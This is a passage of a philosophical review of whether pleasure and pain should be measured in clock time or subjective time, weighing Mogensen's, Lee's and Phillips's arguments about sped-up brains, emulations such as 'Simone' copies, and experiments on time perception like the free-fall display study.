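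Shorter frames avoid that absurdity but create another. At ten frames a second, each frame could last at most a tenth of a millisecond, so an ordinary person would be conscious for only 3.6 seconds per waking hour. With a speedup factor of a million, she would be conscious for 3.6 milliseconds per waking hour.

The limit also assumes that frames keep the same length when they come more often. Mogensen knows of no reason to think they would, even within one person, and he has greater doubts about comparisons between species. If every process in an emulation runs a thousand times faster, frames and gaps should both shrink to a thousandth of their length, so pain would fill the same share of the hour as before and the factor would be exactly 1.

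Computers might be different in one way. In the forum thread under *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, another reader pointed out that raising a processor's clock speed only shortens the wait between steps and does not make signals travel through the processor faster. The reader compared the wait to a period of unconsciousness, which has neither positive nor negative value.

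If that is right, an emulation on a chip that idles 99.9 percent of the time could suffer a thousand times more per hour when an engineer removes the idle time. But this assumes that each processor step carries its own portion of experience. An experience presumably depends on a very large number of steps, and it may not stop whenever the chip is waiting. Once no idle time remains, any further gain in speed has to come from faster or additional hardware, and the limit applies again.

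The gaps don't support the felt-duration view. As Mogensen points out, if closing them makes a pain worse, that is because more clock time then contains pain. A clock-time theorist can accept this and say that people were wrong about how much of a painful minute they actually spent in pain.

### Whether an unimportant-sounding analysis proves anything

The weakest part of Mogensen's case is his inference from cognitivism. He finds that the relative speed of thought sounds unimportant and concludes that felt duration is unimportant if it consists in the relative speed of thought. The same reasoning seems to prove too much. A pattern of activity in certain neurons also sounds unimportant to most people, so if pain is just that activity, it should follow that pain doesn't matter, which nobody accepts.

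Mogensen answers the objection in an endnote. He observes that only about half of philosophers think pain is just events in the brain, so the other half can reject the comparison from the start. He thinks those who do hold this view have a real problem, because they must explain why the view from inside, on which pain plainly matters, should override the view from outside, on which it is one more kind of brain activity. They might say that introspection gives people a specially reliable grasp of their own pain.

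He thinks defenders of felt duration cannot say the same about cognitivism, because cognitivism already describes felt duration from the inside. Everybody knows from experience what it is like for their thoughts to race. Replacing the vague phrase "time feels slow" with "my thoughts are racing compared with what I see" makes the experience clearer to the person having it. If felt duration then stops seeming important to her, that judgement deserves more trust than her earlier one.

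This is a good answer only for someone who finds cognitivism complete. A person who remembers a crash and thinks the slowness was more than her racing thoughts will say that cognitivism leaves out the part that mattered. She can then take the apparent unimportance of racing thoughts as evidence against cognitivism and keep her conviction that felt duration matters. Whether she should give up cognitivism or the conviction depends on how strongly she holds each. The reason to give up the conviction is Mogensen's starting point, that people have only a tenuous grasp of felt duration.

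The answer does not carry over to frames. On the version of the frame theory that Mogensen prefers, people need not be aware of their frames, so a frame count is much more like a description of neurons than of racing thoughts. The fact that a frame count sounds unimportant would therefore prove little. His case against frames has to rest on continuous minds and on the failure of the two attempts to explain why extra frames would matter. That case is stronger anyway, because it does not depend on how a description strikes the reader.

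Some defenders of the subjective-time view will think that neither analysis addresses their position. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues from the principle that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. Besides this principle, the argument assumes only that a short pain when time feels slow can feel exactly like a longer pain when time feels normal. It doesn't require a theory of what felt duration consists in. Mogensen denies that experiences must be equally good or bad if their subjects cannot tell them apart.

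Vacchablogga also suggests why clock time is appealing. A ten-minute pain can be described as ten consecutive one-minute pains, which makes it sound like more pain than a five-minute one. But this settles the matter only if a minute contains the same amount of pain at any subjective speed, which is what the two sides disagree about. So refuting the view that welfare depends on felt duration does not by itself show that it depends on clock time, and someone who thinks both of Mogensen's analyses are irrelevant can still ask for a positive reason to use clock time.

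Mogensen presents his paper as a challenge that shifts the burden of proof to the other side, and has no argument that a better theory of felt duration is impossible. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at between 10 and 30 per cent, and says his view is not very stable. Schukraft had put it at 70 per cent. Mogensen is no more doubtful than Schukraft that the rates differ, but he is more doubtful that the difference matters. He concludes that people should give significantly less weight to fast digital minds than they otherwise might.

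How much less depends on how one handles the remaining doubt. Suppose someone carries the 20 per cent figure over to the copy in the sun, giving a 20 per cent chance that its hour is worth 1,000 human hours and an 80 per cent chance that it is worth one. If she sets the value of a human hour at 1 on both views, the copy's hour is worth 0.2 × 1000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 201 human hours on average, so a fairly sceptical person would still care about it a great deal. If she instead sets the value of the copy's hour at 1 on both views, a human hour is worth 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8, and the copy's hour is worth only 1.25 human hours.

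## The view that experiences have no felt length of their own

Lee argues against what he calls the phenomenal metric, a measure of felt length that belongs to a stretch of experience itself. "Phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like for the person having it. Someone who measures a pain by subjective time usually assumes that the pain has a length the sufferer can feel, but Lee thinks it has no such length.

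A phenomenal metric would be part of what an experience is like. It would belong to whole stretches of experience, such as a minute of toothache, and would give at least rough amounts, so that one stretch could be about twice as long as another. It would also reflect how long the experience feels to its subject. If such a metric existed, the copy in the sun might have a thousand hours of felt pleasure in one hour of clock time, and the subjective-time view would have a firm basis in experience.

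Lee illustrates the issue with two imaginary subjects, Quickly and Slowly. Slowly experiences an event of length *t* the way Quickly experiences one of length 2*t*. If both watch a ball roll across the floor for one second, Slowly's experience is like the one Quickly would have if the ball took two seconds. The names describe how fast the world seems to each of them, so Slowly has the faster mind. A fast emulation watching the ordinary world through a camera would be an extreme case of Slowly.

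Neither subject's senses are faulty, so neither is wrong about how long things take. Lee thinks two minds could really differ as these do. A believer in the phenomenal metric would say they differ because Slowly has more felt time in each clock second. Lee argues against this explanation.

### Illusions within one sense

Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman found that an unexpected sound in a run of otherwise identical ones seems to last longer than the others, but a light flickering at the same time does not seem to flicker more slowly. If a single metric measured the whole stream of consciousness, whatever stretched the sound would also stretch the flicker. Lee also cites evidence that the brain has separate timing mechanisms for different senses and timescales.

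A defender could give each sense its own metric. Lee compares this to replacing one sheet of rubber with a fabric of rubber pieces that stretch independently, and asks how many pieces there are supposed to be.

The question is awkward, but it barely weakens the subjective-time view of emulations. Faster hardware speeds up hearing, sight and pain by the same factor, so separate metrics for each would increase together. The argument matters more for ordinary people, for whom a toothache might seem to last longer while a conversation in the same room does not.

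### Atoms and processes

Lee puts more weight on a dispute about how experience is organised in time. When someone hears a melody, she hears one note come before another. According to the extensional view, which Barry Dainton and Ian Phillips defend, her experience is a process with parts, and she experiences the earlier note before the later one. Lee defends the atomic view, on which a single experience, with no shorter experiences as parts, presents both notes at once, one as earlier and one as later.

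In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*, Dainton distinguishes three kinds of theory. On the first, consciousness is momentary and people are never directly aware of change. On the second, it is momentary but still includes awareness of change. On the third, consciousness extends through time. Lee's view is closest to the second, although his atoms need not be instantaneous. They can last as long as the brain processes behind them and can overlap in a "messy continuum", so he need not hold that experience comes in separate frames.

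If Lee is right, only atoms have a felt character of their own. An hour of toothache is a long series of atoms, and the series has no felt character beyond that of its atoms. One atom may present a note as long or short, but each atom presents time separately, and no single felt timeline runs through the whole hour.

Lee's main argument is based on how brains extract information about time. When a light moves across the retina, it stimulates one position after another, so at this stage the timing of the stimulation encodes the timing of the movement. To register the movement, the brain has to compare these successive stimulations and produce a state that represents the change all at once. Lee thinks experience arises from that final state. But his draft only outlines this argument and then assumes atomism, so a reader who thinks the earlier stages of processing also contribute to experience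 has little reason to accept his conclusion.

### Why richer experience is not longer experience

Someone who believes in felt length could accept atoms and measure how many of them, or how much information in them, there is per second. Lee considers several measures of information, including how improbable the perceived scene is, how many yes-or-no questions it would take to describe it, and how finely the senses distinguish events in time.

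He objects to all of them because a cue for length is not length itself. The brain may use the flow of information as a cue for telling time, much as a person might judge how long a meeting lasted from the number of topics discussed. But a creature could have rich experiences and no mechanism for tracking time, and then nothing would feel long to it. Another creature could perceive duration through a dedicated circuit that ignored information flow.

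Ordinary experience supports him. Hearing picks up much finer timing than sight, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing one's eyes cuts off a lot of information without making time seem to speed up. Lee also applies the objection to Phillips's idea that time seems slow when a person is thinking a lot. Racing thoughts would have that effect only if some mechanism used the pace of thought to measure time.

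This is a strong case against treating density as felt length. It is weaker against Kalish's view, on which the amount of experience depends on the amount of processing whether or not anyone feels the difference. Lee even allows that information flow is an interesting way to measure how much experience someone has. But a woman with a toothache who shuts her eyes takes in far less information and is in no less pain, so Kalish would have to count only some of the processing, perhaps just the part that produces the pain. By that count, an emulation on a faster computer would still have more experience per unit time, because the computer speeds up that part too.

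In *Explaining away temporal flow*, a later discussion of Simon Prosser's work, Lee (2017) accepts that experiences of duration depend on the brain's functional organisation, meaning which states cause which others. Prosser measures subjective time in "A-seconds", units defined by such causal roles. Lee doubts that these roles provide a scale, because two durations may affect a mind differently without that making one subjectively twice as long as the other. He sees no way for someone with Prosser's general approach to get a scale except by appealing to the rate of some internal process, and it is hard to say which one. The choice hardly matters for comparing an emulation with its original, however, because every process in the emulation runs *s* times faster.

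### Length in retrospect

Lee replaces the phenomenal metric with the retrospective view. On this view, the only felt length a five-minute toothache has is the person's sense of how long it has been going on. This length is extrinsic, meaning that the toothache has it only through its relation to something else, in this case a later impression. In this sense, five minutes of pain can seem longer to Slowly than to Quickly.

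This leads to what Lee calls a paradox. Suppose Quickly and Slowly both have a pain of the same constant intensity for five minutes of clock time. If an experience over time is nothing more than what it is like at each moment, nothing in the pains themselves makes Slowly's longer. She may have had more thoughts during the pain, and it may seem longer to her when she reflects on it, but those are facts about her other mental states. Yet most people would expect her to have suffered more.

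One might reply that Slowly feels time passing at a different rate at every moment. Lee answers with an example about a film. Suppose Quickly watches it in two hours and Slowly watches it at double speed in one. Slowly's experience after ten minutes could be exactly like Quickly's after twenty, and so on to the end. Their experiences match although hers unfold twice as fast, so the rate is not something either of them feels at a moment. (Lee's draft gives Quickly the shorter film, which conflicts with his own definition of the two subjects.)

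Lee thinks the paradox remains if atoms last a millisecond instead of an instant, since overlapping atoms can still be paired by clock time. This pairing requires the atoms to overlap. If they came one after another without overlapping, and Slowly's were half as long as Quickly's, she would have twice as many in five minutes, so the two sets would not pair off one to one. The paradox would disappear, but anyone who measured pain by the number of atoms would face Mogensen's objections to counting frames.

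### The costs Lee accepts

The retrospective view makes felt length depend on something that seems irrelevant to how bad a pain is. If a doctor promised to alter a patient's impressions after an hour of pain so that it seemed to have been very short, hardly anyone would find the hour much more acceptable. Lee also mentions anaesthetics that reportedly block the memory of pain without blocking the pain. These disturb people because the patient suffered, whether or not he remembers it.

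A pain can also have several retrospective lengths, because impressions of how long it lasted can change. Just after the pain stops, it may seem to have lasted a very long time, but by evening it may seem to have lasted only a few minutes. Lee gives no reason to prefer one impression over the other. Someone completely disoriented by the pain may have no impression of its length.

Lee has a better account of what these impressions represent. People also have impressions of how long outside events last, though an event such as a thunderclap has no felt length of its own. Perhaps Quickly and Slowly are each detecting a relation between an event's clock length and the speed of the processes their brains use to track time. Their impressions of how long a pain lasts could track the same relation.

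Defenders of the subjective-time view could use this answer, because a relation between clock length and processing speed looks a lot like *s*·*t* and would not change when a memory faded. They could measure pain by this relation while agreeing with Lee that it is not part of how the pain feels. They would then have to explain why the speed of a timekeeping process should affect how bad a toothache is, which is close to the question Mogensen asked about racing thoughts.

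Lee once thought these drawbacks were serious enough to reject his view. He now thinks that introspection does not contradict it. People naturally think that an hour of pain differs in itself from five minutes of pain, but he considers this a theoretical assumption that introspection does not require.

### Why more than hedonism is at stake

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed measuring "experienced utility" by asking people to rate an experience at intervals and adding up the ratings over clock time. If a pain has no length that bears on how bad it is, there is no relevant duration to multiply the ratings by. Lee concludes that hedonism would then be ill-defined, since hedonists rank lives by their total pleasure and pain.

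Non-hedonists need such totals too. An objective-list theorist who values pleasure alongside friendship has to say when one life contains more pleasure than another, and anyone who thinks we have a duty to relieve the greater of two sufferings has to say which is greater. Desire theorists, who count what people want instead, may face the same problem. People want shorter pains largely because they believe that longer ones contain more pain, and Lee suggests that such preferences may need revising if that belief has no basis.

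### The extensional reply

The paradox assumes that what an experience is like over time depends entirely on what it is like at each moment. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, denies this. He thinks the basic units of experience are extended stretches, and that what experience is like at an instant depends on the stretch around it. Dainton estimates that these stretches last about half a second. Suppose a batsman watches a ball travel towards him for half a second. At each instant he is only partway through experiencing its motion, because the complete experience takes the whole half second.

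Phillips thinks reflecting on our experiences supports his view. When traffic lights change from amber to red, people can easily say which of their two experiences came first, but not which experience was itself redder, because experiences have an order in time but no colour.

Phillips also answers evidence that seems to favour atomism. In the "cutaneous rabbit" illusion, a device gives a person five quick taps at the wrist, five more 10 centimetres up the arm, and five more 20 centimetres up. The taps feel spread out along the arm, but if the first five came alone, they would all feel as if they were at the wrist. An atomist can say that a later experience revised an earlier one. Phillips replies that there is no fact about where the second tap felt at an instant that is independent of the experience of the whole stretch of several hundred milliseconds.

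Extensionalists still have to explain why experience has this order. Dainton appeals to a flow that is built into experience, but Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, objects that this leaves the flow itself unexplained. Arstila finds the rival explanations inadequate too, so he does not count this against extensionalism in particular.

Rejecting Lee's assumption allows for a phenomenal metric but doesn't show that one exists. An extensionalist could say that each half-second stretch has a felt length and add these lengths together. If the copy's stretches took less clock time in proportion to its speed, but each felt as long as a human's, its hour would have a thousand times the felt length of a human's. But Phillips holds that the falling climber's experience lasts only one second, so an extensionalist can still measure pain by clock time.

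### Whether clock time wins by default

The paradox may not support the clock-time view, even though Quickly's and Slowly's pains match at every moment and last equally long by the clock. Lee does not think clock length is part of what a pain is like either, and by the same reasoning five minutes of steady pain would feel the same as fifteen. If the badness of a pain depended only on what it was like, the longer pain would be no worse.

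Mogensen avoids this result by holding that a steady pain is worse if it lasts twice as long by the clock, even if every moment of it is the same. That seems right, but it means the badness of a pain can depend on something the sufferer does not feel. A clock-time theorist who accepts this can no longer dismiss the amount of processing merely because nobody feels it.

If Lee's arguments succeed, they therefore leave the choice between the two measures open. But they weaken the subjective-time view more than its rival, because much of the subjective-time view's appeal comes from the thought that the fast mind's pain *feels* longer. Defenders of that view would then need another reason to count a thousand hours of processing as a thousand hours of pain.

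## Whether the same mind run faster has the same amount of experience

The most persuasive reason to count processing rather than clock time comes from imagining the same life simulated at different speeds. Mogensen, who thinks the argument fails, states it most carefully. In the thought experiment, tiny probes spread through the nervous system of a woman called Simone when she is born and record everything her neurons do, down to the molecules, until she dies. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole mental life several times on hardware set to different speeds. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour.

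If an emulation can be conscious, each run creates a new person who has exactly the experiences Simone had. If Simone lived to 80, a run that takes an hour has a speed factor of about 700,000. The person in that run still has the same first day at school and the same bad back in her sixties, and her life never feels fast to her.

Suppose Simone was mildly happy on average, at a welfare level of 1. Measured in clock hours, her life was worth about 700,000 and the one-hour copy's life is worth 1. Many people find this very hard to believe, since the two women went through the same things. Mogensen limits the argument to the part of lifetime welfare that depends only on how experiences feel, so it doesn't matter whether the copy's friends are real. The argument then makes two claims:

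1. This part of welfare is the same for Simone and for every copy.
2. The best explanation is that pleasures and pains count for as long as they feel, not for as long as they last by the clock.

Mogensen would grant the second claim to anyone who can establish the first. He may be granting too much, because the runs share every step of processing as well as their felt length. In the thread that Tomasik started, Pablo Stafforini wrote in 2012 that a program contains the same quantity of pain however fast a computer runs it, and that only the density of the experience changes. Someone who agrees with Lee that experiences have no felt length of their own could therefore still accept the first claim and explain it by the shared processing.

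### Whether the copies could tell the difference

One reason to accept the first claim is that the copies' lives are indistinguishable from the inside. Someone who has been in pain for one minute, but falsely remembers five earlier minutes of it, cannot tell her situation from the end of six real minutes of pain, yet she has suffered much less. Mogensen concludes that, for an experience that goes on over time, the comparison has to cover every moment, including the five minutes in which she was not in pain.

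He therefore pairs each moment of one experience with a moment of the other. The two are indistinguishable if the subject could never know, from how things seem to her at any moment, that her experience has a feature the other lacks at the paired moment. Whether two lives pass this test depends on how one pairs their moments.

If we compare Simone and her copy after the same amount of clock time, they are easy to tell apart. Ten minutes into the one-hour run the copy is 13 years old, while ten minutes into her own life Simone was a newborn. But insisting on this comparison already assumes that clock time is the right basis. If we instead compare them at the same age, such as on their thirteenth birthdays, their lives match throughout, but Mogensen thinks this assumes that subjective time is the right basis.

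The second pairing is easier to defend than he allows, because the engineers built each moment of the copy's life from the recording of a particular moment of Simone's. The pairs follow from how the copy was made and don't depend on any view about welfare. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the argument assumes its conclusion. But a clock-time theorist can accept the pairs and still deny that two lives paired this way must be equally good.

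Relying on what a subject could know also raises a more technical worry. Timothy Williamson has argued that people are not always in a position to know even whether they are in pain. If he is right, two experiences could pass Mogensen's test and still feel different. Mogensen is inclined to think Williamson's argument fails and sets it aside, which favors the view he is attacking.

### A uniform pain of one second or two

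The defender might avoid choosing a pairing by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if *some* one-to-one pairing makes them so, and that indistinguishable experiences are equally good or bad. Mogensen adapts a counterexample from Lee. A mind comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for exactly one second, and abruptly ceases to exist. It remembers only the last few milliseconds, so it has no sense of how long the pain has lasted. Now suppose the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds instead.

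Let *t* be the time since the shorter pain began, and pair each moment *t* with the moment

f(*t*) = 2*t*

in the longer pain. The moment at 0.3 seconds goes with the moment at 0.6, and so on, with nothing left over in either pain. Since every moment feels the same as every other, the subject could never tell paired moments apart. The proposed principle therefore makes the two pains equally bad. Yet the second is like the first at every moment and lasts twice as long, so it seems worse.

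This refutes the principle, but it damages the subjective-time view less than it first appears to. "The same pain for two seconds" can mean that the mind runs at its ordinary speed and stays in pain for another second, or that a computer runs the original one-second pain at half speed. The table compares the two cases, assuming an emulation that updates its model of the brain once per simulated millisecond and a pain with a badness of 1 per second.

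| Pain | Clock time | Updates | Badness in clock time | Badness in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second at ordinary speed | 1 s | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Two seconds at ordinary speed | 2 s | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| The one-second pain, rerun at half speed | 2 s | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |

The formula f(*t*) = 2*t* pairs the first pain with either of the others. On both views, the pain in the second row is worse than the one in the first, so anyone who wants to keep the subjective-time view should give up the principle. But Simone's copies are related to her as the third row is to the first. It is much less obvious that a half-speed rerun is worse, and the conviction that a pain is worse if it lasts another second doesn't help to decide this.

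Mogensen could reply that a uniform pain needn't involve any updates. If nothing changes in the mind during the pain, the second and third rows describe the same thing, and counting updates gives no reason to think two seconds are worse than one.

A working brain probably couldn't be like this, because a steady pain depends on continuing activity. A neuron that fires ten times a second fires ten times in the shorter pain and twenty in the longer one, and the emulation has to recompute its state at every update, even if the state never changes. Even the mind in Mogensen's example has a short memory that holds the last few milliseconds, which presumably has to be refreshed. A mind whose pain was a completely static physical condition would be a real counterexample to counting updates, but it is hard to say whether something completely static could be in pain.

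A uniform pain involves more experience the longer it lasts, even though the state of mind stays the same. Repeated states must therefore count each time they occur, so the amount of experience can't depend only on how many different states a mind goes through.

### A computation has no clock

Another reason to think that all of Simone's copies fare equally well is that they result from the same computation. In the version Mogensen considers, the mind is a computation of the kind Alan Turing defined in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them one at a time, and a table of rules that determines its next step. The machine's configuration is a full description of it at one step, and the computation is the sequence of configurations that follows from the first.

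This description doesn't include how long a configuration lasts or how long the machine takes to reach the next one. A computer that performs a step every nanosecond and a clerk who performs one a year with pencil and paper carry out the same computation. On this view, if that computation is all there is to a mind, the time it takes can't affect how well the mind's life goes.

Mogensen replies that speed may matter to experience even though the computational model leaves it out. Critics of the computational theory of mind, such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, have long objected that Turing machines leave out time, while thinking happens at a certain pace. Defenders usually answer that one can add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation, rather than claiming that pace is irrelevant. Both sides therefore treat the model without timing as incomplete, and Mogensen thinks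 it should also be treated as incomplete for consciousness, which unfolds in time too.

He is right that the lack of a clock in the model doesn't show that time is unimportant, just as a score without a tempo marking doesn't show that tempo is unimportant in music. But psychologists add timing to their models mostly to explain things such as how quickly people react to a light. These explanations compare the timing of brain processes with that of outside events or other brain processes. All of these comparisons come out the same in a simulation that speeds up Simone's whole world along with her brain. So the usual reasons for adding time to a model of the mind don't show that the total time matters.

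One controversial theory might imply that a fast copy of Simone doesn't have her experiences. Mogensen mentions the idea, which he associates with Phillips, that an experience must itself have any temporal property it represents. Taken strictly, this would mean that an experience of a half-second movement has to last half a second, whereas in Simone's one-hour run it lasts less than a microsecond. The argument would then fail at the start. But on Phillips's account, people perceive relative durations, which are the same in every run. On this reading, even his theory lets the copies have Simone's experiences.

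### Two brains with the same events

The argument also works without computers. Suppose two living brains go through the same physical events in the same order, but one does so twice as fast. Its signals travel at twice the speed and the gaps between its neurons' firings are half as long, so it finishes in half the time. Many people will think that the two brains must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain, whatever the right theory of consciousness is.

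A sped-up brain may be physically impossible, since there are limits to how fast tissue can carry a signal. It would be surprising, though, if human brains already ran at the maximum possible speed. *The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that these limits don't stop a brain from running slower, and comparing an ordinary brain with a slow one raises the same question.

A clock-time theorist will say that the events in the two brains are the same only if one ignores how long they last. Each chemical release at a synapse takes half as long in the fast brain. If pain lasts as long as the underlying activity, the fast brain has half as much of it. So the example doesn't prove that the amounts are equal, but it does show that the clock-time theorist has to believe that one brain can suffer twice as much as another without doing anything the other doesn't do.

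A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* made a different suggestion. A digital computer moves through separate states, so perhaps the experience of a mind running on it is a sum over those states and not an integral over continuous time. If state number *k* has a welfare level of *w*ₖ, the total would be

W = Σ *w*ₖ,

and a formula without any time in it can't depend on how fast the computer runs.

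Mogensen answers that experience can come in separate states and still take up time. Each state lasts for a while, and running the hardware more slowly makes it last longer. If Δ*t*ₖ is how long state *k* lasts by the clock, the total could just as well be

W = Σ *w*ₖ Δ*t*ₖ,

which is the clock-time view again. Whether states count once each or in proportion to how long they last is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

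The reader's position ends up close to the clock-time view. He holds that time has a smallest unit, around 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and that a mind has one state per unit. A computer that takes twice as long over the same calculation passes through twice as many units, so if each one counts, the slower run contains twice as much experience. Speed makes no difference only if one counts steps in the mind's processing instead of units of physical time.

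Counting steps is also difficult because the number depends on the engineer, who can update the same emulation once per simulated millisecond or ten times. As far as anyone can tell, the emulation thinks and feels the same either way, and it would be absurd to conclude that ten times as many steps make its toothache ten times as bad. Tomasik's remark that 20 steps of happiness matter equally at any speed therefore needs a definition of a step. The simplest fix is to weight each step by the amount of the original brain's time that it simulates. A thousand steps of one millisecond and ten thousand steps of a tenth of a millisecond then both count as one second, as the subjective-time view implies. Like Kalish's formula, this weighting is much easier to apply to a copy than to a mind with no original.

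### Slowing a happy mind down

The clock-time theorist can answer most of the objections so far by saying that her opponents assume what they need to prove. Very slow minds are a harder problem for her view. The objection below is an inference from the two ways of summing welfare, and neither Mogensen nor his critics make it.

Suppose the copy in the sun is slowed to *s* = 0.001, so that it has 3.6 seconds of mental life in an hour. If its pleasure is as intense as before, then on the clock-time view that hour is worth exactly as much as an hour at ordinary speed. But the computer does only a thousandth of the work, so on this view slowing the copy frees almost all of the processor without reducing the copy's welfare.

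Now fix the amount of computation instead. Let *B* be the number of hours for which it could run the copy at ordinary speed. At a speed factor of *s* it lasts for *B*/*s* hours, so the totals are

W(clock) = *w* · *B*/*s*  and  W(subjective) = *w* · *B*.

With *w* and *B* both equal to 1, slowing the copy to *s* = 0.001 raises its welfare in clock time from 1 to 1,000. At one millionth of ordinary speed, its welfare in clock time is a million. The same computation then takes about 114 years, during which the copy lives through one hour in the sun. Real savings would be smaller, since the machine has to keep the copy's state in memory all that time.

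On the clock-time view, an emulation's welfare per hour stays the same however slowly it runs, so the total welfare in a given sequence of thoughts grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. Yet a fully stopped mind presumably feels nothing, so its welfare per hour would suddenly drop to zero when it stopped. It would also be strange if a mind that took a thousand years to finish one thought were as well off in every one of those years as a person having a pleasant day.

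One answer is to accept the result, since the slow copy feels good at every moment and there are a great many moments. Someone who accepts it can add that the subjective-time view does no better with the slowed emulation in agony, because it counts a year of that agony as less than nine hours. Many people seem reluctant both to discount the year of agony and to credit the slow sunbather with a full hour of pleasure for each hour on the clock. These intuitions can't both be right if pleasure and pain work the same way, so the cases support either side less than they appear to.

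In a note on the simulated-life argument, Mogensen says one might deny that slower runs of Simone's life contain more clock time of good and bad experience, because experience could have gaps. If the engineers slow the computer by lengthening unconscious waits between bursts of experience, the slow copy has the same bursts of pleasure with more blank time between them. Every run of Simone's whole life would then contain the same total clock time of pleasure and pain. A clock-time theorist could accept both that all the copies fare equally well and that slowing a happy emulation a thousandfold loses nearly all its welfare per hour.

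This answer lets the view avoid its strangest result, but only for some machines. If the engineers slowed the emulation by using components that take longer over each step, with no waiting in between, the bursts would presumably get longer too. The emulation's welfare would then depend on a hardware detail that it could never detect and that doesn't affect what it thinks or does. And if each frame of experience lasts until the next one arrives, longer waits would not be blank.

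A clock-time theorist might also question whether the pleasure stays equally intense. If how strongly something feels depends on how many times per clock second certain neurons fire, then a thousandfold slowdown makes the copy's pleasure a thousand times weaker, and each clock hour of it is worth a thousandth as much. Mogensen allows that differences in the rate of experience could bring differences in intensity, though he knows of no good evidence that they do. This answer gives up most of what made the clock-time view distinctive, because if intensity is proportional to speed, summing over clock time gives the same totals as the subjective-time view. It would also mean that the slow copy is wrong when it reports, in its own time, that the sun feels as pleasant as ever.

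Finally, the theorist could deny that a mind this slow is conscious. Perhaps events have to occur within some fixed span of clock time to be parts of one experience. But this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that allows Simone's copies to be conscious. If experience depends only on how a system's states lead to one another, and slowing the whole system leaves this unchanged, there is no obvious speed at which consciousness should disappear.

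### Which theory of consciousness would decide it

Much depends on what sort of thing a pain is. It could be a state, like being hot. A kettle that stays hot for two hours has been hot for twice as long as one that stays hot for an hour, whatever else happens inside it. A theory on which pain is a physical quantity, such as the strength of some field in the brain, would favour measuring it by clock time. Or pain could be more like singing a song. Someone who sings a song quickly has still sung it once, just as a slow singer has. A theory on which pain consists in carrying out certain changes would favour counting the changes.

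Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, does not settle whether a mind run faster has the same amount of experience or less. Kalish's argument that experience keeps pace with processing supports the view that a fast copy goes through the same experiences as the original in less time. It leaves open whether the copy therefore has less experience, because a system can be in a functional state for a longer or shorter time, and the amount of experience might depend on that duration.

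Illusionism would help the subjective-time view more. Illusionists think that consciousness only seems to involve an inner feel beyond what the brain does. In *Draft Amnesty Week response to Mogenson on subjective time*, an outline defending the subjective-time view, Kalish observes that if every process in a body slows down, the neurons still fire the same number of times. Someone who believes in the inner feel can say that each firing now lasts longer and produces more of it. For an illusionist, there are only the brain's processes, which are the same in the slow body as in the fast one. Kalish therefore thinks that illusionism would give the computational argument a stronger basis than Mogensen allows.

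An illusionist still has to say what makes pain bad. She could hold that it is bad for a system to represent itself as being in pain, and that how bad it is depends on how long the representation lasts in clock time. Clock time seems a less natural thing to care about if pain has no inner feel, but illusionism does not rule this view out.

Experiments on emulations could not fill the gap either, at least if they rely on the subjects' reports. Each of Simone's copies complains about her back in the same words at the same point in her life, whether the run takes an hour or 80 years. Even if one copy suffered hundreds of thousands of times more than another, their reports would not show it.

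## What experiments on time perception show

Nobody has run a brain or an emulation at many times its normal speed. The experimental evidence comes from studies that slightly stretched or shrank ordinary people's sense of time, and from comparisons between species. Most of it is about judged duration. Mogensen remarks that almost none of the published psychology of time perception treats felt duration as separate from judged duration.

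If a person's whole brain ran at *s* = 2 while the world stayed the same, several things should change together. She would judge a five-second tone to last about ten seconds, and if asked to press a button after five seconds, she would press it after two and a half. Sounds would seem lower in pitch and flickering lights slower, and she could read a display that normally changed too fast for her. Researchers have looked for each of these effects in people who say that time slowed down, and they have rarely found more than one or two at once.

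### Estimating a length and feeling it drag

Psychologists measure time perception in several ways, and the results don't always agree. In *Experiences of duration and cognitive penetrability*, Figdor separates prospective tasks, in which people know beforehand that they will have to time something, from retrospective ones, in which they don't. Someone asked to hold down a button for one second presumably uses some kind of internal timer, while someone unexpectedly asked how long ago she started reading a page has to work it out from memory.

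Neither task measures whether time seems to drag. To measure that, researchers ask people how fast time is passing. In 2016, Sylvie Droit-Volet and John Wearden compared such reports with estimates of duration. According to Mogensen, they found that for tones of up to half a minute, how fast time felt was unrelated to how long people said a tone lasted or how long they took to produce a matching one. The two were related at longer durations. An older study of boredom, described in Schukraft's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had a similar result. Bored people who had been circling numbers said that time had passed slowly, but they estimated its length about as well as everyone else.

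Getting people to give longer estimates in an experiment doesn't show that anything felt longer to them. The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. A person whose internal timer ran at double speed should overestimate the length of a tone and, when asked to press a button after a set interval, press it early by a matching amount. Schukraft notes that people's results on the two tasks often don't match in this way. A single inner clock that sometimes runs fast would explain this poorly.

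### Falling 31 metres

The best-known test of whether time really slows down in danger is the free-fall experiment by Stetson and colleagues. They built a display, worn on the forearm, that alternated between a number and its negative image. People can read the number when the alternation is slow, but when it is fast enough the two images blur into an even glow. On the ground, 13 people tested by day could no longer read the number when each cycle took about 47 milliseconds. For seven people tested at night, the threshold was about 33 milliseconds.

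The experimenters then set each person's display 6 milliseconds faster than that person's limit and dropped them backwards off a tower into a net. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds. If their vision had sped up by at least a quarter, the number should have become readable.

Seven of the participants also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the fall lasted. After watching someone else fall, they imagined falling themselves and timed it, averaging 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it again from memory, and the average rose by 36 per cent to 2.96 seconds. Part of that increase arose because the first estimate was about 13 per cent shorter than the real fall, while the second was about 19 per cent longer.

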